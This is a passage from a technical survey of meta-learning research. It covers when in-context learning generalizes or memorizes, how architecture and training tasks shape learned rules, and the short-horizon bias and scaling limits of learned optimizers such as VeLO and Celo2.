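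Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on regression, classification, and predicting the next ball from an urn of unknown composition. For each task, they compared the transformer's outputs with an average of the two predictors, weighted by the probabilities from the formula. With only three free constants, the formula gave a close fit over many variations in network width, context length and task size. The mean $R^2$ for regression was 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit), the rank correlation for the urns was also 0.97, and the agreement in classification was 0.92.

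The researchers conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on what one assumes, which seems right but incomplete. The transformer departs from the prior over its training tasks but agrees with a broader analysis that also counts complexity. However, almost any behaviour is optimal under some prior, so calling it Bayesian is informative only if something other than that behaviour determines the prior. Here, the compressed file sizes determine part of the prior, and the fitted exponent $\beta$ determines the rest. The researchers also supplied the two candidate predictors and fitted the formula to sequences from training tasks, not from new tasks.

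Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) reach a similar explanation in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They measured the complexity of the trained networks themselves, using a quantity called the local learning coefficient, instead of compressing a description of the ideal solutions. Agreement between two such different measures makes the trade-off between loss and complexity more credible.

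The speed of learning also matters. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains, systems that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states. A network can predict the next state by recognising which chain produced the sequence and recalling its probabilities, or by counting how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence. Counting also works for chains that were not in the training set.

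Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorize without developing the full counting solution. Near that number, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. Of the 64 networks that Gibson and colleagues trained on 94 chains, some quickly learned to count, while others still had not after 50,000 steps.

The researchers then slowed the learning of the counting circuit without changing the architecture, and the number of chains needed for generalization roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain, the number rose about tenfold. Both results suggest that the circuits compete and that the one that becomes useful first receives most of the later training. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula might fit such changes by adjusting its constants, but it does not predict them.

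### Does the ability to generalize last?

A learned rule often fails on new tasks when it was trained on a moderate number of tasks. Carroll and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding by Panwar and others that transformers can approach ridge regression during training, then move away from it as they specialize in their training tasks. A standard training curve would not show this change, because the error on the training tasks keeps falling. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a model simple enough to analyze mathematically. The training loss falls with both 10 and 100 training tasks, but the test loss rises with 10 and falls steadily with 100.

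For large numbers of tasks the evidence conflicts. Raventós and colleagues saw no reversal above their threshold, but Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorizing in the urn task even at high diversity. Their formula gives the time at which memorizing overtakes generalizing:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for instance, doubling the fraction in brackets would quadruple the time. In the urn experiments, the time grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. The time can also become practically infinite, because $\Delta L$ shrinks towards zero when the stock is so large that the two predictors give nearly the same answers.

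Gibson and colleagues propose a second threshold that could reconcile the two findings. Between 94 and roughly 7,000 chains, their networks learn to count and then, with enough training, switch to memorizing. Above 7,000, the researchers expect counting to persist because the network can't store all the chains. The limit seems to come from the part of the network that turns a recognised chain back into probabilities. In a simplified model, removing one hidden layer from that part lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

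The figure of 7,000 was extrapolated from how the time to memorization increases as chains are added, and a separate extrapolation gave about 5,000. Experiments have therefore shown that generalization can last until the end of training, but not that it lasts forever. A threshold set by the network's capacity would also rise with the network's size, which fits the capacity effect that Raventós and colleagues found in their small model.

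### Regions that meta-training left out

Raventós and colleagues drew their training and test tasks from the same bell curve, so no region of the task space was exclusive to either set. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, withheld part of the space from training. Each of their tasks is a vector of ten weights with length one, so it corresponds to a point on a sphere. Meta-training used only points within a chosen angle of a fixed pole, while the tests covered the whole sphere.

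The researchers trained twelve transformers with angles from 15° to 180°. Those trained with angles below about 120° did well inside the training region and worse outside it. From about 120°, they did roughly equally well everywhere. An exact Bayesian learner with the training prior could not do this, because on a task near the opposite pole it can do no better than the closest direction in the prior's support.

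The change came at about 120° from the pole in both three and ten dimensions. Directions beyond that angle make up only about 6% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which makes the achievement seem smaller, but they make up a quarter of it in three. The angle did not depend on the network's depth, though noise in the targets moved it to about 135°.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 transformers, varying both the angle and the number of training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks failed on new tasks even inside the training region. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow region handled new tasks only in that region, while those trained on many tasks from a wide region handled the whole sphere. So training on many tasks does not guarantee broad generalization if the tasks are all alike.

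Narrow training also has an advantage. Given only a few examples of a task from the region they were trained on, the specialized transformers beat ordinary least squares, the standard method with no penalty on large weights, because their strong prior made up for the lack of data.

A learned rule can also fail on new tasks because of what its training tasks have in common. Goddard and colleagues report that transformers failed when Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) tested them on weight lists orthogonal to those used in meta-training. A likely reason is that ignoring a direction of the input does not hurt performance in training if no training task puts weight on that direction. Goddard and colleagues saw something similar in a transformer trained on tasks within 45° of the pole. Early in training, it used little more than the component of each input in the direction of the pole.

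### Other kinds of function

In *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) tested shifts that change the kind of function. A network reads ten points from a sine curve and outputs the weights of a small specialist network, which predicts the rest of the curve. The training curves all had the same frequency, with amplitudes between 0.1 and 5. Howell compared the results with those of MAML, which takes gradient steps on the ten points.

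| Test curves | Weight-generating network | MAML, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as in training | 0.0003 | 0.119–0.125 |
| Amplitude 5 to 6 | 0.0030 | 0.744 |
| Amplitude 6 to 7 | 0.0232 | 1.859 |
| Frequency 1.2 to 1.5 times as high | 3.80 | 1.78 |
| Frequency 1.5 to 2 times as high | 8.22 | 3.74 |

The numbers are mean squared errors. The weight-generating network predicted taller curves well but failed at higher frequencies. At the highest frequencies, its predictions were worse than predicting zero everywhere, which would give an error of about 4.

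Trigonometry suggests why the two shifts differ. Any sine curve of the training frequency is a sum $a\sin x+b\cos x$, and the best-fitting $a$ and $b$ scale with the heights of the ten points. If the points are 30% higher, the best-fitting curve is too, so a rule that has learned this relation can extend it beyond the training range. But no choice of $a$ and $b$ produces a higher frequency, so the same rule can only return a curve of the training frequency.

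Howell describes the network as confidently wrong, but the experiment measured only error. The specialist outputs a single number with no estimate of uncertainty, which is itself a problem because a user would see an ordinary-looking curve and no warning.

The same approach did poorly on ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. It solved 11.5% of new puzzles that used rules from training and none that used unseen rules. The networks were small and solved few puzzles even when the rules were familiar, so their failure on unseen rules is poor evidence about larger models.

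Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers largely failed to generalize. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz changed the distribution of the inputs $x$. Yadlowsky and others changed the relation between inputs and targets, and their transformers largely failed even after diverse training. Goddard and colleagues suspect that the failures under new inputs came from too little variety in the training inputs, and they found some support for this in their own test.

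### What a transfer bound can promise

Theory can limit how much a shift of this kind may hurt. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, derive a bound for a model that trains on tasks from a distribution $\mathbb{P}$ and meets tasks from another distribution $\mathbb{Q}$. In outline,

$$\text{excess error on }\mathbb{Q}\;\lesssim\;\text{error from limited data}+\text{a term controlled by }\mathbb{W}_1(\mathbb{P},\mathbb{Q})$$

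Excess error is the error beyond that of the best predictor the model could have learned. The limited-data part depends on the number of training tasks, the number of samples from each, and the number of examples in the prompt. $\mathbb{W}_1$ is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance we would have to move probability mass to turn one distribution into the other. Here the distributions are over tasks, and the distance between two tasks is itself a Wasserstein distance between the data they produce.

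More data from $\mathbb{P}$ can shrink only the limited-data term in the bound, while reducing the shift term requires training tasks closer to the tasks the model will be used on. The bound assumes that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the predictions.

The bound is also only an upper limit, so a learned rule can still do well on tasks far from its training tasks. In Goddard and colleagues' experiment, tasks near the opposite pole are far from most training tasks, yet the widely trained transformers handled them about as well as familiar ones. Whether the particular rule found by meta-training still works when tasks shift in a given direction can matter more than the distance between task distributions, which doesn't measure this.

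### Selecting and combining known procedures

Many of these results fit the view that in-context learning mostly selects among procedures a model already has. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) described transformers as having narrow model selection capabilities. *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't* (Jhingran, 2026) supports this view with word tasks such as changing present-tense verbs to past tense. Jhingran left the language model GPT-2 unchanged and trained a small added network that adjusts GPT-2's activations based on a summary of ten examples.

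The added network often scored above 80% on new words from tasks it was trained on. When it was trained on three tasks and tested on a fourth, it scored between 0 and 3%. Jhingran concludes that the summary identifies which task to select but contains no instructions for doing an unfamiliar one.

The experiment also shows that a model can have an ability that examples in the prompt don't bring out. Given ten examples, GPT-2 correctly changed past-tense verbs to the present tense only 18% of the time. With the added network it reached 89%, although GPT-2's weights had not changed. But the experiment used only three training tasks, while Raventós and colleagues needed thousands, and Jhingran allows that many more might produce transfer.

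The circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced show that selection can mean different things. Their memorizing networks select a stored task. When the researchers copied the internal summary of one sequence into the processing of another, the network made predictions using the first sequence's chain. Their generalizing networks don't need to identify a chain, because they estimate its probabilities directly from the sequence. This method works on chains that were not in training, but it would miss a pattern that depends on the last two states, because it is limited to the family of chains it was learned for.

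A task outside the support can still be within reach if its parts are inside. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, consider a plan that divides such a task into $K$ steps, each of which is a task the model met in training. With $N$ worked examples of the whole procedure, the error is at most about

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\beta_k e^{-\alpha_k N}+\varepsilon_k\Big]$$

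The exponential term is the risk of misidentifying step $k$, and it shrinks faster when the examples clearly distinguish that step from similar tasks (a larger $\alpha_k$). For example, pairing Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris does not show whether the task is to name the capital or the largest city. The constant $\beta_k$ reflects the difficulty of the step, and $\varepsilon_k$ is the model's departure from the ideal Bayesian predictor, which may not shrink with more examples. Because the errors add up, ten steps with an error of 2% each could produce a total error of up to 20%, and a large error in a single step can make the final result wrong.

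Tong and colleagues illustrated this by trying to get a three-billion-parameter language model, which they had trained on six-digit addition, to add seven-digit numbers. To add 1,234,567 and 7,654,321, one can add the first six digits of each to get 888,888, multiply by ten, and then add 8, the sum of the last digits. The researchers gave the model extra training on each operation in a plan of this kind, and its step-by-step predictions were fairly stable. Another plan included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably, and worked worse than asking for the answer directly. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the first plan because only its operations received the extra training.

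An unfamiliar instruction for a familiar task is a milder problem. In another experiment, Tong and colleagues gave a much larger language model examples of addition written with a multiplication sign. Its predictions for the correct digits became stable as the number of examples grew. When the sign varied from one example to the next, they stayed erratic even with dozens of examples. Consistent examples can therefore teach a model a new instruction for a task it can already do. For a task it cannot do in one step, the model also needs a suitable plan. Tong and colleagues supplied the plans themselves and did not address how a model would find one.

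## Does the architecture or the set of training tasks decide what a rule can learn?

Most of the experiments above used transformers, so they show how a rule changes with its training tasks but not with the network's architecture. Bencomo and colleagues varied both the tasks and the architecture, meta-training 430 models from four architectures. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) links every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and builds in almost no assumptions about its input. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it processes a shape the same way wherever the shape appears. An LSTM reads its input one item at a time, and a transformer compares all the items with one another.

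The outer loop used Meta-SGD to set starting weights and step sizes, and each network then took a single gradient step on a new task. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks from random starting weights for one to 200 steps with the standard optimizer AdamW. They had chosen each network's depth and width by how well it meta-trained, so the comparison slightly favors meta-training.

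### Four architectures on the same tasks

The concept-learning tasks involve 16 objects that differ in colour, shape, size and pattern. A hidden rule, such as "red and striped", divides them into two groups, and the network must sort them after seeing a few labelled examples. The test rules were new but came from the same grammar as the training rules. With ten examples and 200 training steps from random weights, accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 85.9%, depending on the architecture and on whether the objects came as images or as four-bit codes. After meta-training, the range narrowed to 93.5–94.7%.

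Bencomo and colleagues also used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A network sees five drawings of each of 20 characters and must then recognise new drawings of them, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.05. They meta-trained some models on all 30 training alphabets and others on a subset, then tested the models on 20 further alphabets.

| Architecture | Random weights, 200 steps | All 30 alphabets | Ancient alphabets only | European alphabets only |
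|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.736 | 0.949 | 0.898 | 0.948 |
| Transformer | 0.119 | 0.896 | 0.554 | 0.896 |
| MLP | 0.285 | 0.753 | 0.601 | 0.753 |
| LSTM | 0.083 | 0.260 | 0.107 | 0.256 |

Meta-training on all the alphabets brought the transformer from far behind the convolutional network to within about five points of it. When meta-training used only ancient alphabets (from before 500 AD), the convolutional network lost five points and the transformer lost 34, which left the transformer worse than a convolutional network with no meta-training. In any script, a character stays the same when it moves across the page, and a convolutional network doesn't have to learn this from its training tasks.

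The number of alphabets does not explain the drop, since there were 12 ancient alphabets and only five European ones. (The MLP and the transformer have the same scores for the European set as for the full set to three decimal places, which is surprisingly exact for separately trained models.) Meta-training also cannot make up for every mismatch between architecture and task, as the LSTM's result shows. The LSTM had to read each image as a sequence of 64 patches, and it reached only 0.260 even with all 30 alphabets.

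### Remainders from larger divisors

The third kind of task is modular arithmetic. The network receives whole numbers between 0 and 99 and their remainders after division by a hidden number, the modulus, plus a little noise. It then has to predict remainders. With a modulus of 7, the remainders climb from 0 to 6 and start again, so the curve looks like saw teeth.

When the training moduli were the odd numbers up to 40 and the test moduli were the even ones, all the meta-trained networks performed fairly well. Their mean squared errors on new moduli were between 0.8 and 2.5, far below those of networks that started from random weights. The new curves closely resembled the training curves because the new moduli lay close to the training moduli. For example, 12 lies between 11 and 13.

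In a harder version, the networks trained on moduli 1 to 20 and met moduli 21 to 40 in the test. The LSTM that read the numbers as strings of bits had the lowest error of all on familiar moduli and the highest on new ones:

| Points shown | Meta-trained, familiar moduli | Meta-trained, new moduli | Random weights, 1 step, new moduli | Random weights, 10 steps, new moduli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.027 | 99.4 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
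| 40 | 0.021 | 103.3 | 41.0 | 35.3 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 112.8 | 37.6 | 21.8 |

An error of 112.8 is worse than a constant guess would produce. Over a full cycle, the remainders for modulus $m$ have a variance of $(m^2-1)/12$, which averages about 80 for moduli 21 to 40. A network that always predicted the average remainder would therefore have an error of roughly 80.

More data also made the meta-trained LSTM worse, even though 100 points cover every number in the range. Bencomo and colleagues plotted some of its predictions, which resembled curves with the training moduli even though the data clearly indicated a different function. Apart from noise, no remainder in training was above 19, while a modulus of 40 produces remainders up to 39. More points also make the gradient less noisy, so the single step probably leads more reliably to a curve like those seen in training. The transformer's error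 on new moduli also rose when the number of points increased from 20 to 100, while the errors of the MLP and the convolutional network fell slightly.

The comparison with random weights is limited because the meta-trained network always took one step. It might also have recovered with ten steps, but the experiment did not test this. The number of steps is probably not the whole explanation, since with 100 points even a single step from random weights gave a lower error than meta-training in every architecture. Those one-step results are puzzling, though, because one ordinary update rarely improves a randomly initialized network that much.

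The results suggest that the training tasks largely determine what a rule can learn when new tasks resemble them, and that the architecture matters much less. The architecture seems to matter more when new tasks are different, because its assumptions stay in place whatever the training tasks were. But it helps only if those assumptions fit the new tasks. For example, convolution suits ancient and modern scripts equally well. None of the four architectures has assumptions that suit saw-toothed curves with unfamiliar periods, and all four failed on them.

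### Rules and regularities on a board of tiles

Architecture can matter on familiar tasks too, if several strategies would earn a good score. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues studied this in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020), using a game played on a seven-by-seven board of covered tiles. The player starts with one red tile showing and must uncover all the other red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. A simple rule builds the pattern of red tiles step by step into a chain, a tree or a loop. The agents were LSTMs that learned from rewards over a million games.

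An agent that scores well on new boards may have learned the rules, or only regularities that the rules produce, such as red tiles tending to have red neighbours. To test which it had learned, the researchers made a second set of boards with similar statistics that were not generated by rules. They trained a separate network to predict the colour of a hidden tile on a rule-generated board from all the other tiles. Then they took a random board, hid one tile at a time and recoloured it according to the network's prediction, repeating this for the whole board 20 times. The finished boards closely matched the rule-generated ones in the number of red tiles and how often neighbouring tiles had the same colour.

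People did better on the rule-made boards, while agents did better on the statistical ones, even though separate agents had trained on each kind. On rule-made boards, people chose red tiles more often in the second half of a game, as would be expected if they first worked out the shape and then followed it. The agents' success rate fell in the second half. In one example, people who had recognised a chain followed its direction, while agents kept clicking tiles beside it.

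Kumar and colleagues attribute the result to the agents' meta-inductive bias, meaning that meta-training led this network to a strategy based on statistics even though the training boards contained the rules. They then replaced the agent's first layer with a convolutional one, which has fewer weights and favours patterns among nearby tiles. The new agent made better use of space and beat people on the statistical boards, but it had not learned the rules, and people still beat it on the rule-made boards.

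The comparison with people is hard to interpret. The participants had no practice at the game, but they had a lifetime of experience with lines, branches and loops, so their advantage may come from those earlier training tasks rather than from how brains are built. In addition, a neural network produced the statistical boards, which may make those boards easier for other neural networks.

A larger study, *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), tested four architectures, one of them a transformer, on eight rules, including symmetry, copying and rectangles. On average, all four architectures did better on the statistical boards than on the rule-made ones. However, the LSTM agent did better on rule-made rectangles and crosses, and people did no better on symmetrical boards than on their statistical counterparts.

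Some agents trained only on rule-made boards did better on the network-made statistical boards, which they had never seen. They may have learned statistics, but the same result would occur if network-made boards were simply easier for networks. Individual clicks are better evidence. On one partly uncovered symmetrical board, the agent favoured a tile that symmetry required to be blue, while most people picked one that had to be red. The researchers took such examples from the rules with the largest differences, so they show what the agents' mistakes look like but not how common they are.

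### Training on descriptions

In *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases in machines* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022), the training boards came from people's expectations. Each participant saw a four-by-four board with one tile hidden and guessed that tile's colour, on the understanding that a very simple rule had generated the board. The next participant received the completed board with a different tile hidden. As such a chain continues, the boards depend less on the starting board and more on what people expect to see. The researchers used the 500 most frequent boards and again made a control set with a neural network.

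An agent that trained on the human boards did better on the control boards, as before. The researchers then collected nine to twelve written descriptions of each board and converted each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. During training, the agent had to predict the embedding of the hidden board's description while it played:

$$L = L_{\text{reward}} + c\,L_{\text{description}}$$

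The first term rewards good play, the second is the squared error of the predicted embedding, and $c$ sets the balance between them. With this addition, the agent improved on the human boards and got worse on the control boards, so its pattern of results now resembled people's.

Extra information about the hidden board cannot explain the change. When the agent had to predict the tiles, it did about equally well on both kinds of board. Automatic descriptions that listed the row and column of every red tile also helped, but the agent still did better on the control boards. People wrote descriptions like "U shape", which compress many tiles into one idea. Short computer programs had a similar effect if they could reuse learned parts, such as a routine for drawing a U. Without these parts, the difference between the two kinds of board was not statistically significant.

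The meta-inductive bias therefore depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. In this experiment, the agent and training boards stayed the same, and changing only the extra prediction task changed which strategy meta-training found. However, the boards had only 16 tiles, and collecting enough human descriptions would become expensive in larger environments.

### Counting in formal languages

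If the training tasks determine a rule's prior, changing which tasks are common should change which solutions the rule favours. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, relied on this idea and defined a prior that favoured formal languages with short definitions. A formal language is a set of strings that follow an exact rule, such as some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They sampled languages from the prior and used MAML to meta-train an LSTM on them. The LSTM then learned new languages from small samples about as well as a Bayesian program with the same prior.

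Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, doubt that the LSTM had acquired the prior. Using a set of 5,000 languages, they meta-trained some networks mostly on simple languages and others mostly on complex ones. Given the strings a, aa and aaa, a learner that prefers simplicity should infer "any number of a's", while one that prefers complexity might infer exactly those three strings. The two groups of networks learned new languages equally well.

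Goodale and colleagues also found that meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on the 5,000 if that language required something like counting, such as one whose strings contain equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Other languages helped little. When they repeated the experiment with the GRU, a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but unable to count in the same way, meta-training did not help. They conclude that meta-training gave the LSTM a useful mechanism, probably a counter, rather than a preference for simple languages, but they did not look inside the networks for one.

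On this account, the tasks have to require a mechanism and the architecture has to be able to implement it, but even both together may not be enough. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, tested one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. After learning from 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network had a perfect score on the measure McCoy and Griffiths used, which covers only the 25 most frequent strings. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only for strings with up to 38 a's. After learning from 100,000 strings with up to 37 a's, it did so only up to 45. An LSTM can in principle count exactly, so the architecture did not impose these limits.

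Well and colleagues also trained the network for longer on each new language than McCoy and Griffiths, who had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data. With about 50 more passes, the network fitted its examples better but did worse on new strings in all 56 languages, to varying degrees. Rereading the same examples would not change a Bayesian learner's answer. So ordinary training can weaken a bias in the starting weights, but it does not remove the limits of an architecture.

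Binz and colleagues argue that a meta-learned model can replace the corresponding Bayesian model in psychology. The evidence is good for the small recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues compared with exact Bayesian agents. The formal-language results concern rules encoded in the starting weights, and the training tasks predict the prior of these rules less reliably.

### Reading out a learner's bias

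Since a rule's bias can't be fully determined from its training tasks or architecture, researchers have looked for ways to measure it. They can study an untrained architecture by giving it random weights many times and recording which function it computes each time. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Mingard and others did this in 2025 for functions of true-or-false inputs and found a bias towards functions with short descriptions. The result hardly depended on how they sampled the weights.

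Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, search for the functions that a learner finds easiest to generalize. An outer network labels a set of inputs. The learner trains on about 30 of the labelled inputs and predicts the labels of the rest. The outer network then changes its labelling to lower the learner's error, and the cycle repeats with a new learner. Another loss term rules out the trivial solution of giving every input the same label. When the learner was linear regression, the method found linear functions, as expected.

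To isolate a single design choice, Dorrell and colleagues also train two learners that differ only in that choice, then search for a labelling that one learner generalizes much better than the other does. This would be ideal for comparing architectures, but the search becomes unreliable when the two learners are similar.

Other methods use chains of learners, like the chains of guesses about tiles. In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from data produced by the previous one. If the learners are Bayesian, the influence of the first dataset fades until the prior alone determines the result, as *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* recounts.

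*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network uses what it is thought to have learned when it is given new tasks. In one experiment, networks learned to continue sequences of moves along a line with five positions, and all of them always predicted legal moves. The researchers then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks further on a small labelled sample. A network that uses positions should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the LSTM scored 0.78 and the transformer 0.48. Without the earlier training, they scored 0.46 and 0.27.

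Training on the same data improved both networks but widened the gap between them, whereas meta-training narrowed the gaps in Bencomo and colleagues' tests. This may be because meta-training scores a network on how well it learns new tasks, while Vafa and colleagues' networks only had to predict the next move, which a network can often do without knowing the exact position.

The same researchers trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions implied a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol,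 so the network had to learn from data which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep errors from building up. When their transformer received a long stretch of the orbit, it fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Kepler described orbits. When it received only the last few positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's gravitational force. Input length therefore determined which of two accurate prediction methods the network learned. The researchers could choose the right length because they already knew that, in Newton's theory, the next position depends only on the most recent ones.

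## What do learned optimizers inherit from their training tasks?

For a learned optimizer, each training task is a full training run of another network, the target network, with its own dataset, architecture, starting weights and number of steps. The optimizer can pick up assumptions from all of these. Hand-written optimizers such as Adam also have assumptions, but people have tested them on a wide range of networks, while most learned optimizers are trained on a few small ones.

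### From a gradient to a step

Several current designs build on an optimizer that Luke Metz and others published in 2022. It is an MLP with two hidden layers of four units each and only 197 weights in total. At every training step, the same MLP runs separately for each weight of the target network and reads 39 numbers about it. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, describe these features. They include the weight's value, its gradient, a running average of its squared gradients, and three running averages of the gradient itself, known as momentum. Each momentum average $a$ follows

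$$a \leftarrow \beta a + (1-\beta)\,g$$

where $g$ is the new gradient and $\beta$ is 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, so the averages cover roughly the last ten, hundred and thousand steps. Other features summarise the squared gradients in the same row and column of the weight matrix, or give the number of steps taken so far.

The MLP outputs a direction $d$ and a magnitude $m$, which determine the new value of the weight:

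$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\lambda_1\, d\, e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both 0.001, which keeps the steps small when meta-training begins. Adam's formula divides a momentum average by the square root of the average squared gradient. The MLP can approximate that formula and many others, including some that would increase the loss.

Meta-training adjusts the MLP's weights $\varphi$ to lower the average loss over a training run of $T$ steps:

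$$\min_\varphi\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}L(\theta_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the target network's weights after $t$ optimizer updates. Researchers call a run of these updates an unroll. Differentiating through thousands of steps gives very noisy gradients, so they usually change $\varphi$ slightly at random, compare the resulting losses and move $\varphi$ towards the changes that helped. A method called persistent evolution strategies does this every 50 steps or so without restarting the run. It also records earlier random changes, so their delayed effects still count.

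### Why short runs favour small steps

Meta-training may update the optimizer 100,000 times, and each update requires at least part of a training run. To keep the cost down, researchers use much shorter runs than people need in practice. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this leads to step sizes that are too small. They analysed a quadratic loss with noisy gradients, and a version with two weights is enough to show the effect:

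$$L(u,v)=\tfrac12 u^2+\tfrac12(0.01)\,v^2$$

The loss is steep in $u$ and shallow in $v$. Let the run start at $u=1$ and $v=10$, so that each weight contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient for $u$ contains random noise with variance 1, such as comes from using a small batch of examples, while the gradient for $v$ is exact. With step size $\alpha$, each step of gradient descent gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2]\leftarrow(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]+\alpha^2,\qquad v\leftarrow(1-0.01\alpha)\,v$$

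The $\alpha^2$ term comes from the noise, so a small step size $\alpha$ keeps $u$ closer to its optimum. But $v$ moves quickly only if $\alpha$ is large.

| Step size | Expected loss after 10 steps | Expected loss after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 1, then 0.1 for the last 20 of 500 steps | 0.91 | 0.03 |

After ten steps, the larger step size has gained only 0.08 from its faster progress in $v$ and lost 0.42 to noise. An outer loop that stops there will choose the smaller step size. Over 500 steps, it is much better to take large steps until $v$ is near zero and then small ones to reduce the noise.

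The effect requires both noise and uneven curvature, which are usually present when training a neural network. Wu and colleagues prove that if every direction has the same curvature and noise, choosing the best step size for the next step alone is also best in the long run. When they meta-trained learning rates for real networks with a horizon of 100 steps, the rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

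*Bilevel Optimization and Generalization* (Grosse, 2022), a lecture by one of the paper's coauthors, argues that the problem affects any learned rule that can express a step size. Progress in shallow directions hardly changes the loss over a short run, so the outer loop gets little signal from it. Grosse adds that some papers wrongly reported success because their meta-training had not optimized its objective well enough for the bias to appear. The bias does no harm when the rule will only take a few steps, as in MAML's usual applications.

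Persistent evolution strategies correct the error from dividing a training run into segments, but the run still has to end. Celo2, a recent learned optimizer, was trained on runs of 100 to 2,000 steps, with lengths drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale. Half of these runs are shorter than about 450 steps, and fewer than 2% reach step 1,900.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* that restarting every run from random weights also wastes computation on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. They save the state of a run at its lowest loss and start 80% of later runs from a saved state. This change alone made meta-training unstable, because an optimizer that has learned little accumulates errors over a long run. They therefore first train the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-written one, then gradually shift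 the objective to the task's own loss. With both changes, a small MLP optimizer raised the accuracy of an image transformer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 32% to 75%, compared with 74% for AdamW.

### Thousands of training tasks

Another approach is to meta-train on many more tasks. Metz and others used thousands in 2020 and scaled up further in 2022 with VeLO, the Versatile Learned Optimizer. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning), about ten times the computation used for the language model GPT-3. Some of its training runs lasted 200,000 steps. In VeLO, an LSTM takes statistics about each weight matrix as input and combines a bank of small MLPs into an update rule for that matrix.

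VeLO beat well-tuned hand-written optimizers on many tasks without any tuning of its own. But it did poorly on longer runs and on networks much wider or deeper than those in its meta-training, and it failed on models with more than about 600 million parameters. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) consider it impractical to solve this by including networks of every size in meta-training. A better optimizer would save the most compute on the largest networks, but those networks also require the most compute to train on.

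### Building in stability

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, published in 2022, changed the optimizer instead of adding tasks. They began with noisy quadratics and an update that combines ordinary gradient descent with a learned matrix $P$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-(\alpha I+P)\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

If $H$ is the curvature matrix, each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by $A=I-(\alpha I+P)H$, apart from noise. With a single weight, $A$ is the number $1-(\alpha+p)h$. The distance shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, so $\alpha+p$ must be positive and less than $2/h$. A negative learned $p$ would on its own move the weight uphill. A large enough $\alpha$ corrects this, but a very large one would make the steps overshoot.

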